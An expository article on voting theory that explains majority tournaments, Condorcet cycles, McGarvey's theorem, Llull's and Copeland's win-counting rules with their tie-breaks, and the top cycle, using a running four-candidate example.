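# Choosing a winner from majority comparisons: the Copeland, Llull, top cycle and Banks rules

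## From ranked ballots to a table of majority results

In a ranked election, each voter lists the candidates in order of preference. One way to count these ballots is to compare the candidates two at a time and let the majority decide each pair. A candidate who wins every comparison has an obvious claim to office, but there may be no such candidate, because one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. Many rules have been devised for choosing winners from the pairwise results when this happens. The rules of Ramon Llull in the thirteenth century and Arthur Copeland in the twentieth count each candidate's wins. The top cycle is the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it, and the Banks rule uses cycle-free sequences of candidates. *Tournament Solutions* (Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, 2016) surveys the wider family of rules, all of which start from the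 same table of majority results.

### Five ballots, six comparisons

Suppose five voters rank four candidates, A, B, C and D, from best to worst. Two submit A-B-C-D, two submit B-C-D-A, and one submits D-A-B-C.

We compare A with B by counting how many voters rank each above the other. The two A-B-C-D voters and the D-A-B-C voter prefer A, and the two B-C-D-A voters prefer B, so A wins by 3 to 2. With m candidates there are m(m−1)/2 pairs to compare, which makes six for the four candidates here. In the other five pairs, A beats C by 3 to 2, D beats A by 3 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 0, B beats D by 4 to 1, and C beats D by 4 to 1. Each cell in the table below gives the number of voters who rank the row's candidate above the column's.

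| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **B** | 2 | – | 5 | 4 |
| **C** | 2 | 0 | – | 4 |
| **D** | 3 | 1 | 1 | – |

Candidate x *beats* candidate y when more voters rank x above y than rank y above x. Writing 1 where the row's candidate beats the column's, and 0 where the row's candidate loses, gives a barer table:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |
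| **B** | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| **D** | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

So A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. A full record of who beats whom, with a winner in every pair, is called a *tournament*. The name comes from sport, where a round-robin contest without draws has the same form. Mathematicians draw it as a set of points with one arrow between each pair.

The second table leaves out the size of each majority. All five voters prefer B to C and only three prefer A to B, but both results are recorded as 1. Quite different electorates can therefore produce the same tournament. If only three people voted, one for each of the three rankings above, B would beat C unanimously and the other five results would all be 2 to 1, but each pair would have the same winner as before.

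A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate who beats every other candidate. There can be at most one, since two of them would have to beat each other. The running example has none, because A loses to D, B loses to A, and C and D each lose twice. It has three *majority cycles*, which are sets of candidates who beat one another in a circle. In the first, A beats B, B beats D, and D beats A. In the second, A beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. The third includes all four candidates: A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A.

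If a tournament has no Condorcet winner, it contains a cycle. Every candidate then loses to someone, so we can start with any candidate, move to one who beats that candidate, and continue indefinitely. Because there are finitely many candidates, we must eventually return to one we have already visited, and the steps between the two visits form a cycle. A tournament with a Condorcet winner can also contain a cycle. For example, if we add a fifth candidate, E, whom all five voters rank first, E is a Condorcet winner, but A, B and D still form a cycle.

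### Condorcet's paradox

A voter who ranks A above B and B above D also ranks A above D, so no single ballot contains a cycle. The cycle appears only when we add up the ballots. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published this discovery in 1785, and it is now called Condorcet's paradox.

The textbook example of a majority cycle has three voters and three candidates. One voter ranks A-B-C, one B-C-A and one C-A-B. The first and third voters prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. Each candidate beats one rival by 2 to 1 and loses to the other by the same score. A cycle needs at least three voters. With two, one candidate beats another only when both voters agree on the pair, and two voters who both rank A above B and B above C also both rank A above C.

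Condorcet's own first example, which Barnett translates in *The French Connection*, was messier. It has sixty voters. In modern notation, 23 rank A-B-C, 17 B-C-A, 2 B-A-C, 10 C-A-B and 8 C-B-A. Then A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25.

Voters with consistent rankings can produce an inconsistent group result because each majority is made up of a different set of voters. In the running example, three of the five voters rank A above B, and four rank B above D. Only the two A-B-C-D voters do both, which commits them to ranking A above D. The other three prefer D, so D beats A. Any two majorities of the same electorate share at least one voter, but the voters they share may be a minority.

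The same kind of counting limits how lopsided the results in a cycle can be. When three candidates form a cycle, a single ballot can agree with at most two of the three results, because agreeing with all three would require a circular ranking. With n voters, the three majorities therefore total at most 2n votes, so the smallest contains no more than two thirds of the voters. In the running example, the majorities for A over B, B over D and D over A are 3, 4 and 3, which add up to ten, twice the number of voters. Longer cycles can have larger majorities. For example, four voters with the rankings A-B-C-D, B-C-D-A, C-D-A-B and D-A-B-C produce a cycle of four in which each candidate beats the next by 3 to 1.

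### Majority ties and incomplete ballots

Every pair of candidates in the running example has a winner because the number of voters is odd. If each of n voters ranks all the candidates without ties, the number who prefer x to y and the number who prefer y to x add up to n, so the two numbers can be equal only when n is even. When they are equal, x and y are in a *majority tie*. This differs from a tie for first place, which a rule can produce even when every pair has a winner. A record of who beats whom that allows tied pairs is called a *weak tournament*.

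Voters often rank only some of the candidates, so whoever counts the ballots has to decide how to treat the rest. The usual convention is that a voter prefers every ranked candidate to every unranked one and has no preference among the unranked. The constitution of Debian, a volunteer software project that votes by ranked ballot, states this rule explicitly and also lets voters rank options as equals. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) uses the same convention, which it calls the "weak order model", and notes that election offices running ranked-choice elections already follow it without using the term.

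The convention allows majority ties even with an odd number of voters. Suppose the D-A-B-C voter had listed only D. That ballot would still count for D against each of the others, but it would not count in any comparison among A, B and C. B would then beat C 4 to 0. A would tie 2 to 2 with both B and C, so two of A's three results would change.

An unfinished list can be read in other ways. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, built preference orders from survey ratings of parties and candidates, and placed any party that a respondent had not rated at the bottom. As a check, they filled each gap with the median rating that other respondents gave the same party. This sometimes changed who the Condorcet winner was, but made no real difference to how often cycles appeared. The way an election office counts blanks can therefore affect who wins. How a rule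 should treat ties in the table is a separate problem with several competing answers, and for now every pair is assumed to have a winner.

### McGarvey's theorem

Condorcet's example shows one awkward pattern of majority results, but far more tangled patterns, with many candidates and circles inside circles, can also arise from voters who each hold a consistent ranking. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that whichever candidate we pick to win each pair, or if we let some pairs tie, some collection of rankings produces exactly those results.

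The proof builds the ballots. Suppose the wish list includes "x beats y", and call the remaining candidates z₁, z₂, and so on up to z₍ₘ₋₂₎. Add two ballots:

- x, y, z₁, z₂, …, z₍ₘ₋₂₎
- z₍ₘ₋₂₎, …, z₂, z₁, x, y

Both ballots rank x above y, so x gains two votes over y. The ballots cancel out on every other pair. The z candidates appear in opposite orders on the two ballots, and x and y are above all of them on the first ballot and below all of them on the second.

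We repeat this for each win on the list and pool all the ballots. Each desired winner then wins its comparison by exactly two votes, because only one couple of ballots affects the margin between those two candidates. Any pair with no desired winner is tied. This completes the proof.

As an example with three candidates, suppose we want A to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A.

| Desired win | First ballot | Second ballot |
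|---|---|---|
| A beats B | A-B-C | C-A-B |
| B beats C | B-C-A | A-B-C |
| C beats A | C-A-B | B-C-A |

The six ballots are Condorcet's three, each appearing twice, and every win is by 4 to 2. Without the last row, A still beats B and B still beats C, now by 3 to 1 each, but A and C tie at 2 to 2.

The construction uses two ballots per win, and there are at most m(m−1)/2 wins, so m(m−1) voters always suffice. This total is even, but when the target is a tournament, an odd electorate, which avoids ties, also works. Every margin is then two votes, so adding one voter with any ranking can shrink a margin to one but cannot overturn it, as Brandt and colleagues point out. Removing a voter also preserves every majority, and Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017) use this in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* to show that the smallest electorate for a given tournament always has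 an odd number of members.

McGarvey's method uses far more voters than necessary, since each couple of ballots settles only one pair of candidates. R. Stearns showed in 1959 that far fewer are enough. *A Note on the Voting Problem* (Fiol, 2012) states the bound as m+2 voters for an even number m of candidates and m+1 for an odd number, with ties allowed in the pattern. In 1964, Erdös and Moser cut the number to a constant multiple of m/log m in *On the Representation of Directed Graphs as Unions of Orderings*. They also used couples of voters who mostly cancel out, but had each couple settle more pairs. One voter lists a whole group of candidates and then a second group below it. The other voter also puts the first group on top, but reverses the order inside each group. The couple agrees that everyone in the first group is above everyone in the second, and cancels out on all pairs within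 a group. One couple can handle several such blocks at once if the second voter also reverses the order of the blocks. Most of their proof shows how to split an arbitrary pattern into few enough pieces of this shape.

This can't be improved, except perhaps in the constant, by a counting argument that goes back to Stearns. A voter can rank m candidates in m! ways (m! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to m), so n voters can fill in their ballots in (m!)ⁿ ways. Each pair of candidates has three possible results, counting a tie, so the number of patterns is 3 raised to the power m(m−1)/2. If n voters can produce every pattern, there must be at least as many ways to vote as there are patterns. Taking logarithms and using the fact that m! is less than mᵐ shows that n must be at least about 0.55 times m/ln m.

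For ten candidates, McGarvey's construction takes up to 90 voters and Stearns's takes 12. If there are no ties to reproduce, a step-by-step method in Fiol's note brings the number down to 7, and the smallest number that always suffices is 5. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) reviews earlier results showing that three voters can produce every tournament on up to seven candidates but not every tournament on eight. A companion paper, *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026), reports a computer check that five voters can produce every tournament on up to twelve candidates. It also reports tournaments on 22 candidates that five voters cannot produce. The smallest number of candidates for which five voters are not always enough is therefore between 13 and 22, but its exact value is still unknown.

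A small committee facing a very long list of options thus cannot produce some patterns, but this limit matters little in practice because five voters can already produce every possible tournament on twelve candidates. Restricting voters' preferences is a better way to avoid cycles. If the candidates stand along a single left-right line and each voter prefers those nearer to his or her own position, a Condorcet winner exists. McGarvey's theorem assumes no such order in people's opinions and concerns only what can happen, so it is consistent with Barbaro and Kurella's failure to find any robust cycle in surveys from 253 national elections. A voting rule must still specify who wins whenever there is no Condorcet winner.

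### Rules that use only who beats whom

These rules use only the tournament as input. For each tournament, a rule selects a *winning set* of one or more candidates. The result doesn't depend on the margins or on who cast which ballot, because the tournament contains neither. If two tournaments differ only in how the candidates are labelled, their winning sets must differ only in the same way. Theorists call such a rule a tournament solution, or a C1 function, a label from Peter Fishburn's work of 1977.

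The definition is so weak that a rule that always elects every candidate satisfies it, and so does one that elects whoever has the fewest wins. It doesn't even guarantee that a Condorcet winner is chosen. Showing that one of these rules is better than another therefore requires further argument.

It follows from the definition that every rule of this family elects all three candidates when A beats B, B beats C, C beats A and nobody else is running. The winning set cannot be empty, so we can assume that it contains A. If we rename the candidates so that A becomes B, B becomes C and C becomes A, the three results become "B beats C", "C beats A" and "A beats B". These are the same results as before, so the rule must give the same winning set. But the old winner A is now called B, and names cannot matter, so B must be in the winning set too. Rotating the names once more shows that C is also in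 it. The same argument works if we start with B or C instead of A.

A three-way tie seems unavoidable in Condorcet's three-voter case, since the ballots are symmetrical and any rule that treats all voters equally and all candidates equally would produce one. A tie is harder to accept in his sixty-voter case, where B beats C by 24 votes and A beats B by only 6. Condorcet's general method, as Barnett explains it, discards the totals once each pair has a winner, but he went back to them for cycles. He proposed accepting the results in order of size, starting with the largest majority, and ignoring weaker ones that contradict those already accepted. This means accepting B over C, then C over A, and dropping A over B, which elects B. A rule that uses only the tournament cannot distinguish B from the other two and must declare a three-way tie.

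This is a real drawback, but defenders of these rules accept it so that the result depends only on which candidate a majority prefers in each pair. Majority preference is a well-supported basis for choosing. With two candidates, as Brandt and colleagues note, a few weak principles are enough to single out majority rule, and nearly all common voting rules agree with it. The approach also works for problems where margins may not exist, such as comparing options on several criteria.

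Larger tournaments are usually less symmetrical than a three-cycle, and then the renaming argument rules nothing out. In the running example, A and B have two wins each, and C and D have one each. A renaming that preserves the results could therefore only swap A with B or C with D. Neither swap works, because one candidate in each pair beats the other. The only renaming that preserves the table is the one that changes nothing, so the definition allows any of the fifteen nonempty sets of candidates to be chosen.

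## Counting wins: Llull's and Copeland's rules

The simplest way to choose a winner from the table is to count how many rivals each candidate beats and elect the one who beats the most. Llull, a philosopher and missionary from Majorca, described this rule, and Copeland, an American mathematician, proposed it again in 1951. Most researchers now call it Copeland's rule.

### Llull's three texts on elections

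Llull wrote three texts about how religious communities should elect their leaders. *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems* (Hägele and Pukelsheim, 2001) prints all three with English translations, and *The Augsburg Web Edition of Llull's Electoral Writings* (Drton, Hägele and colleagues, 2016) reproduces the manuscripts.

The earliest text, *Artifitium electionis personarum*, was probably written between 1274 and 1283. Only one copy survives, a hurried fifteenth-century transcript in the Vatican Library, and nobody had edited it before 2001. In the text, sixteen members of a chapter elect a prelate from among themselves. Each member has a letter from b to r, and a triangular figure has one cell for each pair of letters, or 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 cells. The electors swear to consider holiness of life, knowledge and wisdom, and a suitable disposition of the heart.

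The two people in the first cell then leave the hall, and the other fourteen declare under oath which of them is worthier. Whoever gets more votes receives a dot beside his letter, and if the votes are equal, both get one. Three copies of the figure, kept in different places, receive the same dots. The chapter repeats this for all 120 cells and elects the person with the most dots. If two or more people tie for the most, they leave the hall, and the rest swear again and vote between them. If that vote is also tied, the chapter draws lots. The use of lots surprised Hägele and Pukelsheim, because the Church had banned them from its elections in 1223. They estimate that the whole procedure would have taken ten to twenty hours.

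Llull's second version is in his novel *Blaquerna*, which he finished in about 1283. Twenty nuns need a new abbess, and one of them, Natana, explains a method she has heard of. The nuns first choose seven electors, who add two names to their own, making nine candidates and 36 cells. The winner is the one with "the most votes in the most cells". The nuns elect Natana, who is so unhappy about it that she checks the 36 cells for a mistake.

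That phrase about votes and cells is ambiguous. Martin Honecker, who studied Llull's electoral writings in the 1930s, treated winning the most votes overall and winning the most comparisons as the same rule, but they can elect different people. Hägele and Pukelsheim argue that Llull meant the number of comparisons won, since the nuns record only the winner of each comparison, so the vote totals can't be calculated. Colomer (2013), in *Ramon Llull*, also concludes that Llull did not propose a count based on rank order, and sees his exhaustive comparisons as anticipating Copeland's procedure.

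The third text, *De arte eleccionis*, describes a series of one-on-one votes in which wins are not counted, although popular accounts usually credit it with the counting rule. Llull dated it 1 July 1299, in Paris. The first two candidates stand before the chapter, the loser of the vote sits down, and the winner faces the third candidate. This continues until the last candidate has had a turn, and whoever is then standing is elected. With nine candidates the chapter holds eight votes instead of 36, and with sixteen it holds 15 instead of 120. The misattribution is understandable, because the text opens with the same triangular figure of 36 cells and Llull praises the method for comparing everyone in the chapter.

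Llull may have thought that it made no difference which method a chapter used. He believed that one candidate was the worthiest in God's eyes and that an honest vote would reveal who it was. Hägele and Pukelsheim show that if there is one true ranking, and the majority follows it in every comparison, the person at the top beats everyone and wins under both methods. In their example with nine electors, three of whom have mistaken rankings, elimination finds the right person in eight votes. The full set of 36 comparisons gives that person eight dots and the others seven, six and so on down to none, which reproduces the true ranking.

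A majority cycle breaks this agreement. In the running example, if the candidates come forward in alphabetical order, A defeats B and then C, but then loses to D. D is elected after winning one comparison, and a different order could have produced a different winner. A chapter that counted wins would have placed D in the bottom half. Hägele and Pukelsheim found no evidence that anyone ever used any of the three systems.

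### The Copeland score

Copeland described his version in notes for a seminar on applications of mathematics to the social sciences at the University of Michigan. He called it a "reasonable" social welfare function, a rule that turns ballots into a ranking of all the candidates. The notes never appeared in a journal, but the rule took Copeland's name because political scientists had paid little attention to Llull.

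When every pair has a winner, a candidate's *Copeland score* is the number of candidates he or she beats. It is the sum of the candidate's row in the table of ones and zeros. In the running example, A and B each score 2, while C and D each score 1, so the winning set is A and B.

Some authors subtract losses from wins instead. This gives the same winners, because a candidate with w wins against m−1 rivals has m−1−w losses, and the difference, 2w−(m−1), increases with w. A Condorcet winner scores m−1 and every other candidate scores less, having lost at least once, so the rule elects the Condorcet winner alone.

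We can also see Copeland's rule as electing whoever comes closest to being a Condorcet winner. To turn a candidate into a Condorcet winner, we would have to reverse all of that candidate's pairwise losses, and the number of losses is m−1 minus the Copeland score. The candidates with the most wins therefore need the fewest reversals, as Brandt and colleagues point out. A needs one reversal (the loss to D), B needs one (the loss to A), and C and D need two each.

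But we can measure closeness in other ways. Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, compares a candidate who has one loss, by 6 votes, with a candidate who has two losses, by 4 votes and by 2. The first is closer to beating everyone if we count the results that must be reversed, but the second is closer if we count the extra supporters each would need. Five new ballots with the second candidate on top would overturn both losses, while the first candidate would need seven. Counting extra supporters leads to a different rule, called minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst loss is smallest. So closeness supports Copeland's rule only if we have already decided that the size of a majority should not matter.

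### Why level scores persist

Copeland's rule can produce ties for first place that no single extra ballot can break. Most other voting rules produce ties for first place only by coincidence. If two candidates in an ordinary election have the same number of votes, one more ballot can break the tie, and such ties become very rare as the electorate grows. Suppose we replace each ballot in the running example with a thousand copies. There are now 5,000 voters and every majority is a thousand times larger, but A and B still have two wins each. The closest pairs are a thousand votes apart, so one more voter could not change any score. In *Split Cycle*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) say that Copeland's rule fails single-voter resolvability, the requirement that one suitable extra ballot can always turn a tied winner into the only winner.

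In elections with three or four candidates, Copeland's rule names a single winner only when there is a Condorcet winner, whom we could find without the rule. Suppose there is no Condorcet winner. With three candidates, all three have one win. With four, nobody has three wins, and the scores must add up to six because there are six comparisons. If fewer than two candidates had two wins, the total would be at most 2+1+1+1 = 5, so at least two candidates must share the lead.

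With five candidates, Copeland's rule can pick a single winner even when there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose A beats B, C and D; B beats C; C beats D and E; D beats B and E; and E beats A and B. There is no Condorcet winner, but A has three wins and nobody else has more than two. If we ignore the candidates' names, there are twelve possible tournaments on five candidates. Four have a Condorcet winner, and Holliday lists the five in which candidates tie for the most wins. In the other three, Copeland's rule picks a single winner although there is no Condorcet winner.

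How much this matters depends on how often there is no Condorcet winner. Holliday knows of only two such cases among more than 300 American political elections with ranked ballots and at least three candidates. A committee choosing among many similar proposals may face such cases more often, and any public election law has to cover them even if they are rare.

### Four ways to separate the leaders

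Four methods for separating the leaders draw on different figures. For A and B in the running example, the figures are:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Wins over the other leader | 1 | 0 |
| Combined wins of the candidates defeated | 3 | 2 |
| Borda score | 8 | 11 |
| Smallest loss, in votes | 1 | 1 |

One method is to run the rule again with only the leaders, A and B. A beats B, so A wins. This resembles Llull's second vote, except that it uses the original ballots. Brandt and colleagues note that Copeland's rule elects A and B from the full field but only A when the field is just A and B, so applying the rule again to its own winners can change the result.

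Rerunning the rule doesn't always help, because the leaders may themselves form a cycle. Holliday discusses a version that then elects the leader with the smallest loss to another leader, and shows that it can behave strangely. Suppose that the pattern of wins is the same as in the running example, but that A beats B by 100 votes, D beats A by 300 and B beats D by 500. The leaders are A and B, and A wins because A beats B. Now suppose that D beats C instead of losing to C. D then has two wins as well, so A, B and D are the leaders and form a cycle. B wins because it has the smallest loss of the three. The winner has changed from A to B because of the result between C and D, although neither A nor B did any better or worse against anyone.

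Another method takes account of the quality of the opposition by adding up the scores of the candidates each leader has defeated. A defeated B and C, who have 2 + 1 = 3 wins between them, while B defeated C and D, who have 1 + 1 = 2, so A wins again. We can repeat the process, using the new totals as the scores for the next round. A and B are level again in the third round, at 3 each, but after many rounds each candidate's share of the total approaches a fixed value, about 0.32 for A, 0.28 for B, 0.17 for C and 0.23 for D. D finishes above C because D's only win was over A. The Kendall–Wei method ranks the candidates by these limiting shares, which form an eigenvector of the table of ones and zeros, meaning that multiplying them by the table only rescales them.

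Both methods use only the tournament, so by the renaming argument neither can separate the candidates in a plain three-way cycle. To separate them, we have to bring back the sizes of the majorities.

The economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin suggested in 2004 electing the leader with the highest Borda score. The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1781, gives a candidate m−1 points for each first place, m−2 for each second place and so on down to zero for last. A candidate's total equals the sum of his or her row in the table of votes, because each voter contributes one point for every rival ranked lower. A has 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 points and B has 2 + 5 + 4 = 11, so this method elects B. B gains from beating C by 5 to 0 and D by 4 to 1. If we delete C and D from the ballots before counting Borda points, A wins 3 to 2. So whoever writes the rule must specify whether eliminated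 candidates count towards the Borda scores.

The last method elects the leader with the smallest loss. It doesn't break the tie in the running example, where A and B each lost once by a single vote, but such ties would be rare in a large electorate. If 2,001 voters submit A-B-C-D, 2,000 submit B-C-D-A and 1,000 submit D-A-B-C, A loses to D by 999 votes and B loses to A by 1,001, so the one extra A-B-C-D ballot makes A the winner.

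### Most wins, smallest loss

Holliday proposes this last method for American elections in which four or five candidates advance to a general election. Alaska already holds such elections with four candidates, but it counts the ballots by instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes.

For up to four candidates, Holliday proves that five conditions leave no other choice. He considers only rules that depend on the margins between candidates, and only elections in which no two margins are equal. The conditions are:

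- Proximity to Condorcet: suppose x would become a Condorcet winner if one of x's margins improved by n votes, but y would not become one even if all of y's margins improved by n. Then y cannot be the sole winner.
- Independence of irrelevant defeats: a change in one margin between two candidates other than x and y cannot move the victory from x to y.
- Win monotonicity: if x is the sole winner, and one of x's wins and one of y's wins over somebody other than x grow by the same amount, x is still the sole winner.
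- Win dominance: if x beats y, and also beats everyone y beats by at least as much as y does, y cannot be the sole winner.
- Rare ties: if no two margins are equal, there is only one winner.

When there is a Condorcet winner, the proximity condition with n = 0 excludes every other candidate. When three candidates form a cycle and each beat the fourth, win dominance excludes the fourth, and the proximity condition then picks the candidate with the smallest loss.

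In the hard case, which has the same pattern of wins as the running example, the proof must show that C and D cannot win. Suppose D wins. We enlarge D's win over A and B's win over C by the same huge amount, and by win monotonicity D still wins. Next we reverse the result between A and C, so that C now beats A by the largest margin of all. C beats D and also beats A by more than D does, so win dominance excludes D. A and C now have huge losses, while B's only loss is the original one to A, so the proximity condition excludes A and C. B must therefore win. But this last step changed only the margin between A and C, which cannot change the winner from D to B. This contradiction shows that D could not have won. A similar argument excludes C, and the proximity condition then chooses whichever of A and B has the smaller loss.

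Holliday also shows that none of the five conditions follows from the other four. For instance, the Borda tie-break violates the proximity condition, even with an extra step to break ties in Borda score. In one of his examples, it elects a candidate whose margins total 16 over a rival whose margins total 14, although the rival has the smaller loss.

"Smallest loss" is ambiguous with five candidates, though not with four, because all five can have two wins and two losses. Suppose one candidate loses by 6 votes and by 2, another loses by 4 and by 4, and everyone else loses by more. Holliday had earlier suggested comparing each leader's worst loss, which would elect the second candidate. He now compares each leader's smallest loss, which elects the first. A swing of 3 votes would turn the first candidate's loss by 2 into a win and give that candidate the most wins outright, and no other candidate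 could gain a win with so small a swing.

To prove that the conditions determine the winner for five candidates, he replaces closeness to being a Condorcet winner with closeness to having the most wins outright. He also adds a condition called immunity to spoilers, which requires that if x would win without y in the race, and x beats y, then y's entry must not make a third candidate win. The theorem does not cover six or more candidates.

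How strongly these theorems support the rule depends on how convincing their conditions are, and some are weaker than others. Holliday describes win dominance as probably the least compelling of the original five, because it can exclude a candidate who has few wins but only narrow losses, and minimax sometimes elects such a candidate. The new proximity condition for five candidates assumes that a candidate with more wins than anyone else should be elected, which a critic of Copeland's rule would dispute. Holliday acknowledges this and uses the condition to choose between versions of the rule rather than to persuade critics.

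Better Choices for Democracy, an American advocacy group, campaigns for the proposal under the name Consensus Choice Voting. The system elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise it elects the candidate with the most wins and breaks ties by the smallest loss. *How Consensus Choice Voting Could Strengthen U.S. Democracy*, in the Harvard ALI Social Impact Review, argues for the system on the ground that partisan primaries eliminate the candidates with the broadest appeal before the general election. This supports electing Condorcet winners, but it gives no particular reason to count wins when there isn't one, and many other rules would serve the campaigners equally well.

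### Conditions that single out Copeland's rule

Copeland's rule without a tie-break also follows from three conditions. The first is the earlier assumption that names do not matter. The second is that reversing every result in a majority cycle must leave the winning set unchanged. The third is that if a winner turns one loss into a win while every other result stays the same, that candidate must become the only winner.

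Copeland's rule meets both conditions. When we reverse a cycle, each of its members gains one win and loses one, so no score changes. When a winner gains another win, only that candidate's score rises.

To see that no other rule meets them, take two tournaments in which every candidate has the same score, and mark the pairs whose results differ. From the first tournament to the second, each candidate loses as many wins as they gain. We can therefore start at a marked win in the first tournament, move to the loser, who must also have a marked win, and continue until we return to a candidate we have already visited, which completes a cycle. We set this cycle aside and repeat until no marked pairs remain. Reversing all these cycles turns the first tournament into the second, so the two have the same winning set. The winning set therefore depends only on the scores.

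It follows that candidates with equal scores win or lose together, since exchanging their names leaves the list of scores unchanged. Now suppose that x is a winner although y has a higher score. We turn x's losses to candidates other than y into wins, one at a time. After each step x is the only winner. If x draws level with y, this is a contradiction, because y should then be a winner too. If x runs out of such losses before drawing level, then x has lost only to y, and y has beaten everyone. Reversing the result between them makes x the only winner, but it also exchanges their scores. Since x won with the lower score before the reversal, y must win with it afterwards, which is again a contradiction. So the winners are exactly the candidates with the most wins.

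This proof relies mainly on the condition about cycles. Accepting that condition means treating the results in a majority cycle as cancelling out, much as two opposite ballots do, so anyone who thinks a cycle contains information about its members has a reason to reject the rule.

Ariel Rubinstein published a characterization of the full ranking by number of wins in 1980, using the principle that results among other candidates should not affect how two candidates rank against each other. Henriet characterized the choice of winners in 1985. Merlin (2003), in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*, points out a limitation of such results. Henriet's theorem starts from the tournament, so it cannot be carried over to rules that start from the ballots, such as the Borda count. It can show that Copeland's rule is special among rules that use only the tournament,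 but it gives no reason to restrict ourselves to those rules.

### Strong and weak opponents

The score counts all wins equally, so beating the weakest candidate is worth as much as beating the strongest. In the running example, C and D have one win each, but C beats D, while D beats A, one of the leaders. Many people would feel that D has achieved more. Similarly, Copeland's rule ties A and B, even though A beats B and B's two wins are over the bottom two candidates. A candidate can also rise by beating extra rivals who have no chance of winning, which makes the rule sensitive to who else is running.

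Defenders usually reply that the rule is simple. Brandt and colleagues call it perhaps the first idea that comes to mind for choosing from a tournament, and anyone with the table can check the result by adding up the rows. This simplicity is valuable in public elections. Holliday quotes the writer William Poundstone, who joked that explanations of how Condorcet methods handle cycles scare off anyone without a doctorate. "Most wins" needs no such explanation, because sports fans are used to league tables.

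The sporting comparison suggests a better defence than simplicity, which alone would not justify a bad rule. In a round-robin league, everyone plays everyone else, so nobody gets an easier schedule. B had the chance to beat A, and D had the chance to beat C, but neither did. A candidate who defeats a strong rival and loses to a weak one has not obviously done better than a candidate who does the reverse.

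Weighting wins by the strength of the opponent also has a drawback. We can only judge strength from the other results in the table, so the comparison between two candidates depends on contests in which neither took part. In the running example, adding up the scores of defeated candidates puts A ahead of B by 3 to 2. If D had beaten C, the same calculation would give A, B and D two points each, even though no result involving A or B had changed. The plain count ties A and B in both cases.

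## The top cycle: the smallest group that beats everyone else

In the running example, Copeland's rule elects A and rejects D, although D beats A. D's supporters could fairly ask why someone who beats a winner is not also a winner. Nobody can make this complaint about the top cycle, because no candidate outside it beats anyone inside it.

### Dominant sets

A *dominant set* is a nonempty group in which every member beats every candidate outside it. The full list of candidates is always a dominant set, because no candidates are outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate alone forms a dominant set.

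The only dominant set in the running example is the full list. If a dominant set contains A, it must also contain D, which beats A, and then B and C, which both beat D. If it contains B or C, it must contain A, which beats both. If it contains D, it must contain B, and therefore A.

An election in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, a teaching text on majority rule, has a smaller dominant set. Three voters rank the candidates A-B-D-C, B-C-D-A and C-A-D-B. A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D, each time by 2 to 1. So A, B and C form a dominant set, and the only other dominant set is the full set of candidates. D loses to everyone even though it is the only candidate no voter ranks last.

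Of any two dominant sets, one contains the other. Suppose neither of two dominant sets X and Y contains the other. Then some candidate x is in X but not in Y, and some candidate y is in Y but not in X. Since X is dominant, x beats y, and since Y is dominant, y beats x, which is a contradiction. The dominant sets are therefore nested, and with finitely many candidates there is a smallest dominant set, called the *top cycle*.

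*Complexities of Majority Voting* credits Ward with the first explicit statement of this idea, in 1963. The statistician I. J. Good rediscovered it after hearing a looser version from a colleague, and tried to prove in *A note on condorcet sets* (1971) that a smallest dominant set exists and is unique. The existence proof has a gap. It removes losing candidates one at a time, and assumes that whenever a smaller dominant set exists, some remaining candidate beats no other. One of Good's own diagrams is a counterexample. It has two cycles of three candidates, and everyone in the first cycle beats everyone in the second, so all six candidates beat somebody. The theorem is still true, as the argument about nested sets shows.

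### Paths of wins

The top cycle can also be defined using paths. A path is a list of candidates in which each beats the next, and the top cycle consists of the candidates who can reach every other candidate along some path. Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein prove in *The Computational Complexity of Choice Sets* that the two definitions agree.

To show that members of the top cycle can reach any candidate y, let R be the group containing y and everyone who can reach y. Nobody outside R beats a member of R, because that win would be the first step of a path to y. With no majority ties, every member of R therefore beats every candidate outside it, so R is a dominant set. The top cycle, as the smallest dominant set, lies inside R, so all its members can reach y.

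An outsider, however, cannot reach any member of the top cycle. A path from an outsider to a member would have to include a step where an outsider beats a member, and no outsider beats a member.

In the running example, A beats B and C and reaches D through B. B beats C and D and reaches A through D. D beats A and reaches B and C through A. C beats only D, so it reaches A through D and needs three steps to reach B, going through D and then A. The definition does not limit the length of a path, so C is in the top cycle too.

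This definition makes it easy to justify a result to voters. In *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports*, Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2025) look for the fewest pairwise results that guarantee a candidate's place in the winning set, whatever the other results are. For the top cycle, it always takes m−1 results, where m is the number of candidates, because the paths need one win over each of the other candidates. In the table, C beats D, D beats A and A beats B, which is enough to put C in the top cycle whichever way the remaining three results go. With ten candidates, nine results are enough for the top cycle, while proving that someone is a Copeland winner can take 36 of the 45.

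### Finding the top cycle

Every member of the top cycle has a higher Copeland score than every outsider. Suppose the top cycle contains k of the m candidates. Each member beats all m−k outsiders, so it has at least m−k wins. Each outsider loses to every member and can beat at most the m−k−1 other outsiders. The candidates with the most wins are therefore always in the top cycle.

This gives us a place to start, and Brandt and colleagues describe an algorithm that builds the rest of the set from there:

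1. Count each candidate's wins, and put the candidates with the most wins in the set.
2. Add every candidate outside the set who beats someone in it.
3. Repeat step 2 until nobody outside the set beats anyone in it.

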